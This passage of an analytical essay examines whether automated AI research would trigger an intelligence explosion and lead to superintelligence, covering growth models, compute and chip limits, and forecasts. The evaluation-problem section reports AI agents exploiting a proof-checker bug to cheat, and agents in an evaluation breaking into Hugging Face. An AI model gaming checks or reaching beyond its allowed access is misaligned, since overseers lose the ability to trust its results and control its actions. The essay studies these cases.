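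Automated researchers could also train on open-ended work directly instead of relying on transfer. In *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an AI coach assessed each of a model's responses and turned the assessment into written lessons, from which the model then learned. This worked better than a single numerical score, including on open-ended tasks that the model hadn't practised. But because the lessons depend on the coach's judgment, they can't correct a mistake that the coach shares.

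*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict real events and rewards it based on the outcomes. Automated researchers can use this method to train on slow feedback, at least when a question has a definite answer. The method is harder to apply to decisions, because a company that launches one product never learns how the alternative would have sold.

The transfer experiments used small models, and none tested whether practice on mathematics or code helps with work whose results take months to appear. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn to other kinds of work. If they don't, automated researchers would improve AI fastest at work that a program can score, including much of AI research. They would need other sources of feedback to improve it at the rest. Human judgement could help, perhaps enough for AI to match the median person at most office tasks. To match the best professionals,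 AI would probably also need results from real use, and automating the research would not make those results arrive sooner.

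## Would progress accelerate once AI research is fully automated?

Fully automating AI research would probably speed up AI progress at first, because an AI company could run far more automated researchers than it could hire human ones. It is much less certain that progress would then keep getting faster. Researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The explosion is software-driven if better algorithms, data and code are enough to produce it without more computing hardware. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that it may not if improvements get harder to find, or if research runs short of something other than labour.

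### How many automated researchers there could be

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce with a single division. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. The workforce is then

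10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would need about as much computation to run as today's systems. The first such systems may need more, because current models often do better when they use more computation on each problem. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example in which an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for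 its customers.

High running costs might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in about one to three years, although part of the fall in prices came from better hardware.

Eth and Davidson guess that with 20 million researchers, the time AI software takes to double in efficiency might shrink from about six months to one or two. They call this speculation, but it suggests they expect an enormous increase in labour to make progress roughly three to six times faster, rather than thousands of times.

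### How the feedback loop works

So far this is a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, there must be a loop in which automated researchers find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more or better researchers, who then find the next improvement. This loop is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. Full automation would strengthen it, because the workforce could grow without hiring people.

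Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which could keep progress from accelerating. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. As long as the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes six papers instead, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

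Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation that economists use for innovation. A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which software improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, the rate less than doubles, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 1, the percentage rate of progress from a fixed workforce halves each time software quality doubles.

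Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the quality of the software. If new algorithms halve the computation needed to run a researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. If the algorithms make training more efficient instead, a company can train a more capable researcher with the same hardware. Chan and colleagues assume that this gain is also worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives

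dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage pace of progress:

(dA/dt)/A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and the pace rises as software improves. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The two definitions agree when λ is 1. In their example, r is about 1.7 when the second doubling takes three papers and 0.63 when it takes six.

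### A worked case

To see how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had estimated both numbers for three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues took the averages. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The time for nine doublings is

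4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is 512 times better and progress is about 11 times as fast. At ten times the present pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

Suppose instead that extra labour achieves less, with λ at 0.80. Nobody has measured this value; it only illustrates what happens when r is below 1. The table compares the two cases with the threshold between them, keeping β at 1.01.

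| | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1.01 | λ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.39 | 1 | 0.79 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 14.4 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 78 months |
| Pace afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times as fast | The same | 27% as fast |

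Progress can stay rapid for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes one month because the new workforce is so large. In that case, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. On their very rough figures, that is comparable to a year of current progress from software and hardware combined.

The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high. With that value, ten times as many researchers would make 25 times as much progress, whereas economists usually expect λ to be 1 at most because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r is 0.99 and progress doesn't accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r don't necessarily fall with λ, because β could be lower too. But even if r stays at 1.39, with λ at 1 the pace would take about 23 months to rise tenfold, rather than 17, because the speed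 of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. The conclusion that progress would accelerate is therefore uncertain, and the 17-month figure is even less certain.

### How well researchers know r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in this debate as "shakier than most people realize" and call for experiments.

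One weakness of these estimates of r is that they measure labour by counting the people who have published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work also helped. Chan and colleagues point out that this distorts the estimate if the neighbouring field grew at a different rate. If its workforce grew faster, for example, the count understates the growth in effort behind the progress, and the true r is lower than estimated.

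Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is higher, at about 1 to 4. They start from earlier estimates by Epoch AI, including 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. They also divide the median rate of progress in algorithms generally, 28% a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, which they say deserves "an especially large grain of salt".

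They then raise these estimates because they leave out much of what improves AI. Developers can make a finished model more useful with further training or better tools, which might increase r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as greater efficiency might double it again. Both adjustments are informal, and the high end of the range depends heavily on them.

A more serious problem is that the historical estimates of r may be too high for a software-driven explosion. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, so an estimate that relates progress only to the number of researchers may credit them with gains that more computing power made possible. For example, the transformer greatly improves models trained with a lot of computation but helps small ones relatively little, so it would have been much less useful if companies had never built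 larger computers. A software-driven explosion would have to take place without such growth in computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues show how severe this could be with a deliberately extreme formula. Let T be the computing power for training, A the quality of algorithms and C the capability of the resulting model, with

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the company lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms. Even if an automated workforce made major discoveries in this case, AI wouldn't improve until more hardware arrived.

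Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so rigidly. Researchers may also have focused on methods that work at large scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of hardware would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the hardware they already have.

A rough calculation suggests how much growth in computing power could matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return to research of about 1, counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort. If labour's share of that effort is 55%, as Redwood Research assumed, and computing power stays fixed, r is 0.55 × 1, or 0.55. With the higher return of 2.1, which assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, r is about 1.15. Uncertainty about the return to research is therefore enough to put r on either side of the threshold.

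Both values could be too low because they count better AI only as more of the same labour. Chan and colleagues observe that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If a more capable model can find ideas that no number of weaker ones would find, labour grows by more than the equation allows, and progress could accelerate even with a lower measured r.

r must eventually fall below 1, whatever its value now, because a fixed set of computers can't become infinitely intelligent. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient after full automation before reaching effective limits. The nine doublings in the worked case amount to a factor of less than 10^3. If that assumption is right, those limits wouldn't stop an explosion early, though r could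 drop below 1 for other reasons long before then.

### Experiments need computing power

Even with a large enough r, a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold automated researchers back. How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explores this with a standard economic formula. With equal weights on labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C), both measured relative to today, it is

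research effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At values near 1, they are close substitutes. When ρ is negative, even an unlimited supply of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. At ρ = −0.2, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and research effort approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

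A 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of software progress into 12 days, but it wouldn't last. Improvements keep getting harder to find, and once research effort has reached its ceiling, it can't grow to compensate. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that the pace starts at 30 times today's and halves with every doubling of software quality. The first five doublings would take less than five months in total, instead of nearly two years at today's pace. By then progress would be back to about its original speed, and software would be 32 times better, rather than thousands or millions of times better.

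Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed enormously over the history of AI, and a shortage of either has not yet halted progress, which suggests that ρ isn't far below zero. But this argument counts all computation equally. It is weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, since a company can never run many of those.

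Parker Whitfill of METR and Cheryl Wu of Yale examined this possibility in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, each 1% of the size of its largest training run. An algorithm that doubles the effectiveness of all computation would let it run 200 experiments of the old size. But its largest training run would also be twice as powerful, so the laboratory could still run only 100 experiments at 1% of that size.

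Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power by looking at what companies did when the relative price of the two changed. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they describe the findings as inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to keep growing. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports University of Chicago research which found that the improvements most valuable at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. But developers already use small training runs to predict some features of much larger ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

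Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments that would help settle the question. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make the experiment cheaper. A simpler alternative would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

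### When some tasks resist automation

The equation assumes that AI does all of the research, so no hard-to-automate tasks remain. But a company might automate nearly everything and still need people for a few tasks, such as choosing research directions. Eth and Davidson note that if those tasks take 5% of people's time today, people could put 20 times as much effort into them once AI did the rest. By Amdahl's law, research still couldn't speed up more than about 20 times unless AI helped with those tasks too. To double that limit, AI would have to do half of the remaining work.

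An acceleration could therefore continue without full automation as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model that includes both hardware and software research. According to Chan and colleagues, they found that automating both kinds of research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate. There are no data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow research.

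Including hardware also changes the condition for acceleration, because each field can help the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe a general rule that Davidson and colleagues derived. It uses a table of how strongly a 1% improvement in each input speeds up the growth of every input. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Either field would slow down on its own, because 0.7 is less than 1, but together they have a dominant eigenvalue of 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1, so both accelerate.

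Automated research can also speed up and then stall because the part AI was improving has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". If a program already runs at half of its greatest possible speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit when AI speeds up only one stage of training, because the other stages still take as long as before. A company that saw its progress double during a spurt could easily mistake a temporary gain for the start of an intelligence explosion.

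### Limits to parallel work

Twenty million researchers can't necessarily do in a day what 20,000 would do in three years. Some problems have to be solved in order, because nobody knows the next question until the last experiment has finished. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, studied this limit in a July 2026 paper on how far research can be split into parallel parts. Chan and colleagues cite it when they warn that the growth equation may not apply to extremely large amounts of labour.

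Their worked case starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the sudden increase in labour when automated researchers take over. If the workforce grew a thousandfold at that moment and λ were 1.40, progress would immediately become 1,000^1.40, or about 16,000, times as fast. That is hard to believe, since a year's worth of research would take about half an hour. At λ = 0.5, the same workforce would make progress about 32 times as fast. Economists have tested such equations mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, where workforces expand gradually, and those data provide little evidence about a thousandfold jump.

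Automated researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. Eth and Davidson note that an AI could work out a plan and then copy itself, so that every copy already understands the plan. A company could also use some of its computing power to make a few automated researchers think faster instead of running more of them, which would help with problems that have to be solved in order. These advantages might raise λ above the value for human researchers, but automated researchers would still have to wait for an experiment that takes a week.

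### The time between rounds

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement immediately helps find the next one. But a company may have to train a new model before it can use what it has learned, and large training runs can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each loop takes the "generation time" and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

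In the worked case, the doubling time falls below three months by the third doubling and reaches about 16 days by the ninth. Suppose instead that a new generation of automated researchers appears only every three months and the workforce stays the same in between. With the same λ, β and starting pace, software would be about 18 times better after 18 months, compared with about 1,900 times under the original equation. Nine doublings would take about 27 months instead of 17. Progress would still accelerate, since the first generation would improve software by 40% and the ninth more than threefold, but would take much longer to become extreme.

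The original equation also implies that software becomes infinitely good after 19 months. Ord shows that this hyperbolic growth, which Solomonoff first discussed, would require rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short. Solomonoff imagined researchers who run on computers and keep doubling the speed of those computers. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each round produces a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, however quickly the improvements grow.

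Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, and Ord considers this the more realistic form of an explosion. In the plausible sequence he describes, progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, each round gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. Most of the acceleration in this sequence happens while people are handing the research over to AI, and full automation brings rapid but steady growth.

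Some rounds of improvement are already short. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, whereas developing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord doubts that the quickest rounds could achieve much on their own, because an unchanged model would soon run out of ways to improve its own tools. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving one model with additional training instead of starting again. More efficient training would also shorten training runs, but a company can't use the same saving both to finish sooner and to train a more capable model.

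The minimum generation time limits how extreme an explosion could become but does little to make it safe or slow. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would still get a decade of progress every year. He also warns that we can't tell what comes next from measurements over a short period. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, the figures would fit the standard equation, which reaches infinity, but they would also fit a curve that never does.

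### Whether AGI has to come first

The growth equation starts at full automation, so it can't show whether AGI arrived before or after that point. In their simplified example, Eth and Davidson call the researchers AGIs, but the calculation uses only the researchers' ability to write papers. They define full automation as a system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Such a system might also match the median person at most other mental work, or fail at much of it.

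Evidence about r matters most for the bridge view. If r is below 1, the jump in labour could still speed up progress for a time, but progress would then slow, and AI's own research would be less likely to carry AGI to superintelligence. The first-step view doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration, but if full automation comes before AGI and r is above 1, the acceleration could be a main cause of AGI.

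Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner AI research is fully automated, the more room for improvement will remain, and the more likely r is to be above 1. A specialized system that took over AI research years before AGI would have more easy discoveries left to make than a general system that took over later.

It is also unclear how far a rise in A would make AI generally intelligent or superintelligent. In the simplest version of the equation, better software only lets a company run more copies of the same researcher. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody has yet modelled a true intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms and are all the loop needs, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration, concentrated in work that is easy to check, is more likely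 in the near term. If that happened before AGI, automated researchers could make AI software hundreds of times more efficient while AI was still worse than the median person at many jobs.

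## Does superintelligence depend on AI doing AI research?

The bridge view's third claim is that the main route from AGI to ASI is the acceleration in AI progress once AI does all the research. Even if that acceleration happens, superintelligence might come about mainly in some other way. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the fullest account of the period after AGI, in a report published in June 2026 and later revised. They describe four routes: more scale, new methods, large collectives of AGI systems, and recursive improvement. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists the same four and claims that the literature converges on them, but one of the three works it cites for this is the DeepMind report.

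By Genewein and colleagues' standard, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish about ten times sooner. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't build an ASI to solve the problem for them.

### Could people get there without AI researchers?

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In theory, scaling could be enough to reach superintelligence, because if thinking is a search through possible explanations and plans, a more powerful computer can search further. But blind search soon takes too much computing power. Strong chess programs search only a small part of the possible games, and most of their strength comes from choosing that part well. Genewein and colleagues expect more computing power to help a single AI system only up to a point,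 after which further progress needs new ideas. Giving today's models more time to think also stops helping fairly quickly. People could supply the new ideas, as they have until now, but AI systems that do research could supply them sooner, and could also design better chips and prepare more training data.

The second route consists of such ideas. People invented the transformer and could presumably invent its successor, but nobody can forecast when. Candidates include memory that a system can keep updating and internal models of the world that let it simulate the consequences of a plan. Automated researchers could try many more candidates than people can, but they would still need computing power to test them at large scale.

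Large collectives depend least on further AI research. A company can copy an AGI along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience directly. If the human team in the definition has 20,000 experts, ten years of their work is 200,000 working years. A collective would need 200,000 expert-level members to finish that work in one year, assuming it divides perfectly. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could run 20 million automated researchers, so the number of members is unlikely to be the obstacle. Coordination might also be easier than in a human organization, because an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

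The members' ability is a bigger problem, since a crowd of median people can't replace a good physicist. The first AGI will probably be superhuman at many tasks, which helps, but all its copies will share its weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of identical models can gain from working together. They think large enough groups would probably become superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", which may mean doing more work rather than better work. People could organize these groups themselves, while AIs doing AI research could find better ways to organize them and cheaper ways to run each member.

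Only the fourth route, recursive improvement, requires AI to do AI research by definition. Genewein and colleagues don't think ASI needs an intelligence explosion. Setting aside explosive self-improvement, they expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. This forecast still allows for ordinary research help from AI, so it isn't a forecast that people would reach ASI by themselves.

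### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Genewein and colleagues compare the mechanisms of recursive improvement to three processes that made humans more capable. They liken better code and hardware designs to genetic evolution, better data and stored knowledge to culture, and division of labour to cooperation.

Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes an example of AI improving code. Andrej Karpathy had spent months reducing the time needed to train a small chatbot, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, to just over two hours on eight chips. In March 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent called Autoresearch, which reduced the time to 1 hour 48 minutes within two days and to 1 hour 39 minutes five days later, an improvement of 18% in all. None of its changes was especially novel, but Karpathy had missed them. The agent didn't become any better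 at research, however, because the chatbot it improved was much weaker than the model the agent ran on.

AI systems can produce data for training better systems, which can then produce better data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays board games, used a neural network to suggest moves and a search procedure to look ahead from them. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested. DeepMind trained the network on the results, so the next search started from better suggestions. Developers could do something similar with language models by letting a model reason at length and training its successor on the best answers. This could also help if they run out of text written by people, which may happen later this decade. But models trained carelessly on their own output can stop improving or get worse, and even AlphaZero's gains eventually levelled off.

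People may also keep doing some of the data gathering for a while. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized.

Division of labour would work by saving computing power. If each agent in a collective specializes, the collective can do the same work with less computing power and use the rest to run more agents, which can specialize further. There is little evidence for this mechanism so far. People specialize partly because learning a profession takes years, whereas a general model can take on a new role when its instructions change. Shi and colleagues got worse results from specialized research agents than from identical ones.

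None of these mechanisms requires AGI, and AlphaZero was far from being one. Genewein and colleagues describe weak loops, in which people still take part, as "arguably already at play". Their examples include automated searches for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design. These loops rule out a strict bridge view, on which AI contributes to AI research only after AGI. They don't rule out the weaker view that AI's contribution becomes decisive only after AGI, because a chip that AI helped design may have brought AGI only slightly closer.

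Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear what role recursive improvement would play after AGI. It might fizzle out quickly, or the resources needed to sustain it might grow too fast. But they also think that AGI systems could speed up AI research even if each was no better at it than a person, because a company could run many of them at high speed.

### What could hold this route back

One obstacle is that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They think this obstacle may be minor for AI, because effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers at the same cost after roughly 15 months. But much of that growth comes from better algorithms, which are also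 products of research, so they partly assume the progress they need to show. More automated researchers would also need more experiments.

A more speculative friction is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors. It holds that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. For example, a modern model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity if it's trained on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. If the barrier is real, AI would have to form new concepts from observations of the physical world and test them there, and each round of improvement could take as long as the experiments.

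The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because no person with only that knowledge could have worked out general relativity either. People needed centuries of observation and argument, which the imagined model doesn't get. The need for physical experiments is a stronger point. It matters more for ASI, which has to be superhuman in physics and biology too, than for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Automated researchers could improve AI software quickly and still have to wait for the results of physics and biology experiments.

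Governments or companies could also slow AI research deliberately, after an accident or a public backlash. Genewein and colleagues assume that researchers will make AI safe enough to use. If that doesn't happen, companies may not be able to trust automated researchers with much of the work, which would hold back this route more than the others.

### The evaluation problem

In every round of improvement, someone or something has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to measure general intelligence above the human level, and automated research would need such measurements often and quickly.

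A simple example shows why this could stop the loop. Suppose an AI system proposes changes to itself, half of which make it 1% better and half 1% worse, and a judge decides which to keep. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the system is about 2.2 times as good after 100 accepted changes. If the judge is right 60% of the time, it is about 1.2 times as good. At 50% the judge is guessing, and the system stops improving however many changes it proposes. A judge who understands less and less of what the system does will get closer to guessing. If the system also learns to propose changes that fool the judge, the judge's accuracy can fall below 50%, and the system gets worse.

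A judge can be less capable than the system it evaluates, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could never have discovered. In chess, the rules determine who won, so programs far above human level can keep improving by playing each other. Evaluation is a more serious problem for work that is as hard to check as to do, such as deciding whether a research programme is worth ten years of funding. ASI has to be superhuman at that kind of work too. Even the definition of ASI is impractical as a test, since nobody could organize a ten-year contest against tens of thousands of experts for each new model.

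Automatic checks can also fail when AI agents find flaws to exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents began to struggle, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters. Mathematical proof should be one of the easiest things to check, so the result is discouraging for fields where checking is harder.

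Genewein and colleagues don't regard such cases as isolated accidents. Their examples include a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Developers design automatic tests for the behaviour they expect, but a large group of agents under pressure to score well may find behaviour that nobody anticipated.

There are two broad ways to measure progress once AI exhausts the available tests. AI systems could write tests for each other or compete directly, as chess programs do, but it is unclear how to cover general intelligence with a manageable number of contests. Developers could instead judge AI by open-ended results such as scientific progress. These are harder to fake, but they arrive slowly, and a research loop that must wait years for each result can't produce an intelligence explosion. People doing AI research without AI's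 help would face the same problem, but automated researchers would reach it sooner because they would exhaust the available tests much faster.

### Would AGI have to wait for chips?

Another argument accepts that AI's research could bring about AGI, but denies that this would bring ASI much closer:

1. AI systems reach AGI through routine research, by building training tasks for the skills they lack.
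2. The result is a broad system with skills that people already know how to train. Going far beyond human ability takes skills that people haven't managed to train into AI, and AGI has no obvious advantage at doing so.
3. A given amount of computing power puts certain better algorithms within reach. AGI would find them in months instead of years, and then have to wait for more computing power.
4. The supply of chip-making machines limits how quickly computing power can grow.

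These machines are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is their only significant maker. By this argument, the machines may limit the world to between 100 and 200 gigawatts of new AI computing a year (the industry measures data centres by the power they use).

Dylan Patel, who analyses the chip industry, gave the calculation behind such figures in an interview in March 2026. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced silicon wafers, each of which goes through an EUV tool about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

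75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

A gigawatt a year therefore needs about 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 existing tools and expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030. If production rises evenly, there will be roughly 700 tools at the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year at 3.5 tools per gigawatt.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not a firm limit. The true figure could be lower because some tools will make chips for phones and other products, and tools delivered late in 2030 will have little time to work that year. If half the tools made AI chips, the figure would be 100 gigawatts. It could also be higher, because Patel ignores improvements to the tools, which already do more than twice as much as early models, and ASML could expand faster than he expects. ASML's customers could afford to pay much more, since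 tools worth about $1.2 billion support a data centre worth about $50 billion, but its suppliers would need years to expand.

The calculation does support the claim that growth in computing power will slow. If the number of tools rises from 250 or 300 to 700 in about five years, it grows roughly 20% a year, while Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware now grows 2.5-fold each year. AI companies have expanded faster than the supply of tools by taking capacity from makers of phones and personal computers, but Patel thinks they can't take much more. Research also has to compete with paying customers for the same chips, as Helen Toner of CSET told Hindustan Times.

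The online essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) extends the argument by distinguishing how fast AI thinks from how fast it learns. A language model may produce text hundreds of times as fast as a person, but it acquires a deep new skill only when someone trains the next model. Training takes weeks or months, and researchers spend most of that time waiting for computers, so replacing them with AI saves little time.

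In the essay's slow scenario, AGI arrives between 2028 and 2032 and first has to expand industry with robots that build more robots. Once this industry doubles every year, it grows about 1,000-fold in ten years (2^10 = 1,024). Training the next model then takes a thousandth of the time, and ASI follows by about 2050. AGI still does the research that leads to ASI, but industrial growth determines when that research succeeds.

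The essay presents this as an upper limit, not a prediction. It says someone could at any time invent a faster way for AI to learn, and gives a 50% chance of a rapid rise to superintelligence by 2032. Readers objected that newer chips are faster, so the number of machines matters less. The reply was that transistors no longer shrink much and that future chips will need more EUV passes per wafer.

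The argument depends on its third premise, which is less well supported than the chip figures. Nobody knows how many useful algorithms remain to be found for existing computers, and the evidence on this is as inconclusive as it was for the growth equation.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

ASI doesn't seem to strictly require AI to do AI research. People could keep improving AGI themselves and organize it into ever larger collectives until one outperformed any human organization. But they would have to run millions of AGI systems for other work while forbidding them to do AI research, even though that would be among their most profitable uses. Without such a ban, AI would probably do much of the research on all four routes, so it is hard to say whether recursive improvement would be the "main" route.

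AI research by AI is also not enough to produce superintelligence. Automated researchers would need reliable ways to judge their results, enough computing power for experiments and, for subjects such as biology, data from the physical world. A company with brilliant automated researchers but poor tests could spend years improving its AI's scores without making it much more intelligent.

AI's own research would very probably help, and how much it mattered would depend on how long it took to get from AGI to ASI. If it took only a year or two, people would have had little time to invent new methods or build more chip-making machines. AI's research would then be the most likely explanation, unless collectives of the first AGI systems were already enough for ASI. If it took twenty years, chip supply and human research could explain much more of the progress, and the bridge view's third claim might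 be false even if AI had done useful research throughout.

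## In what order do forecasters expect the milestones, and how far apart?

Most forecasts date a single milestone, such as full automation of AI research or AGI, so they can't be used to tell which comes first. The most detailed exception is the AI Futures Project's model, which puts full automation of coding first, followed by full automation of AI research, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and finally ASI. The group has changed its dates several times but kept that order.

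### From a scenario to a model

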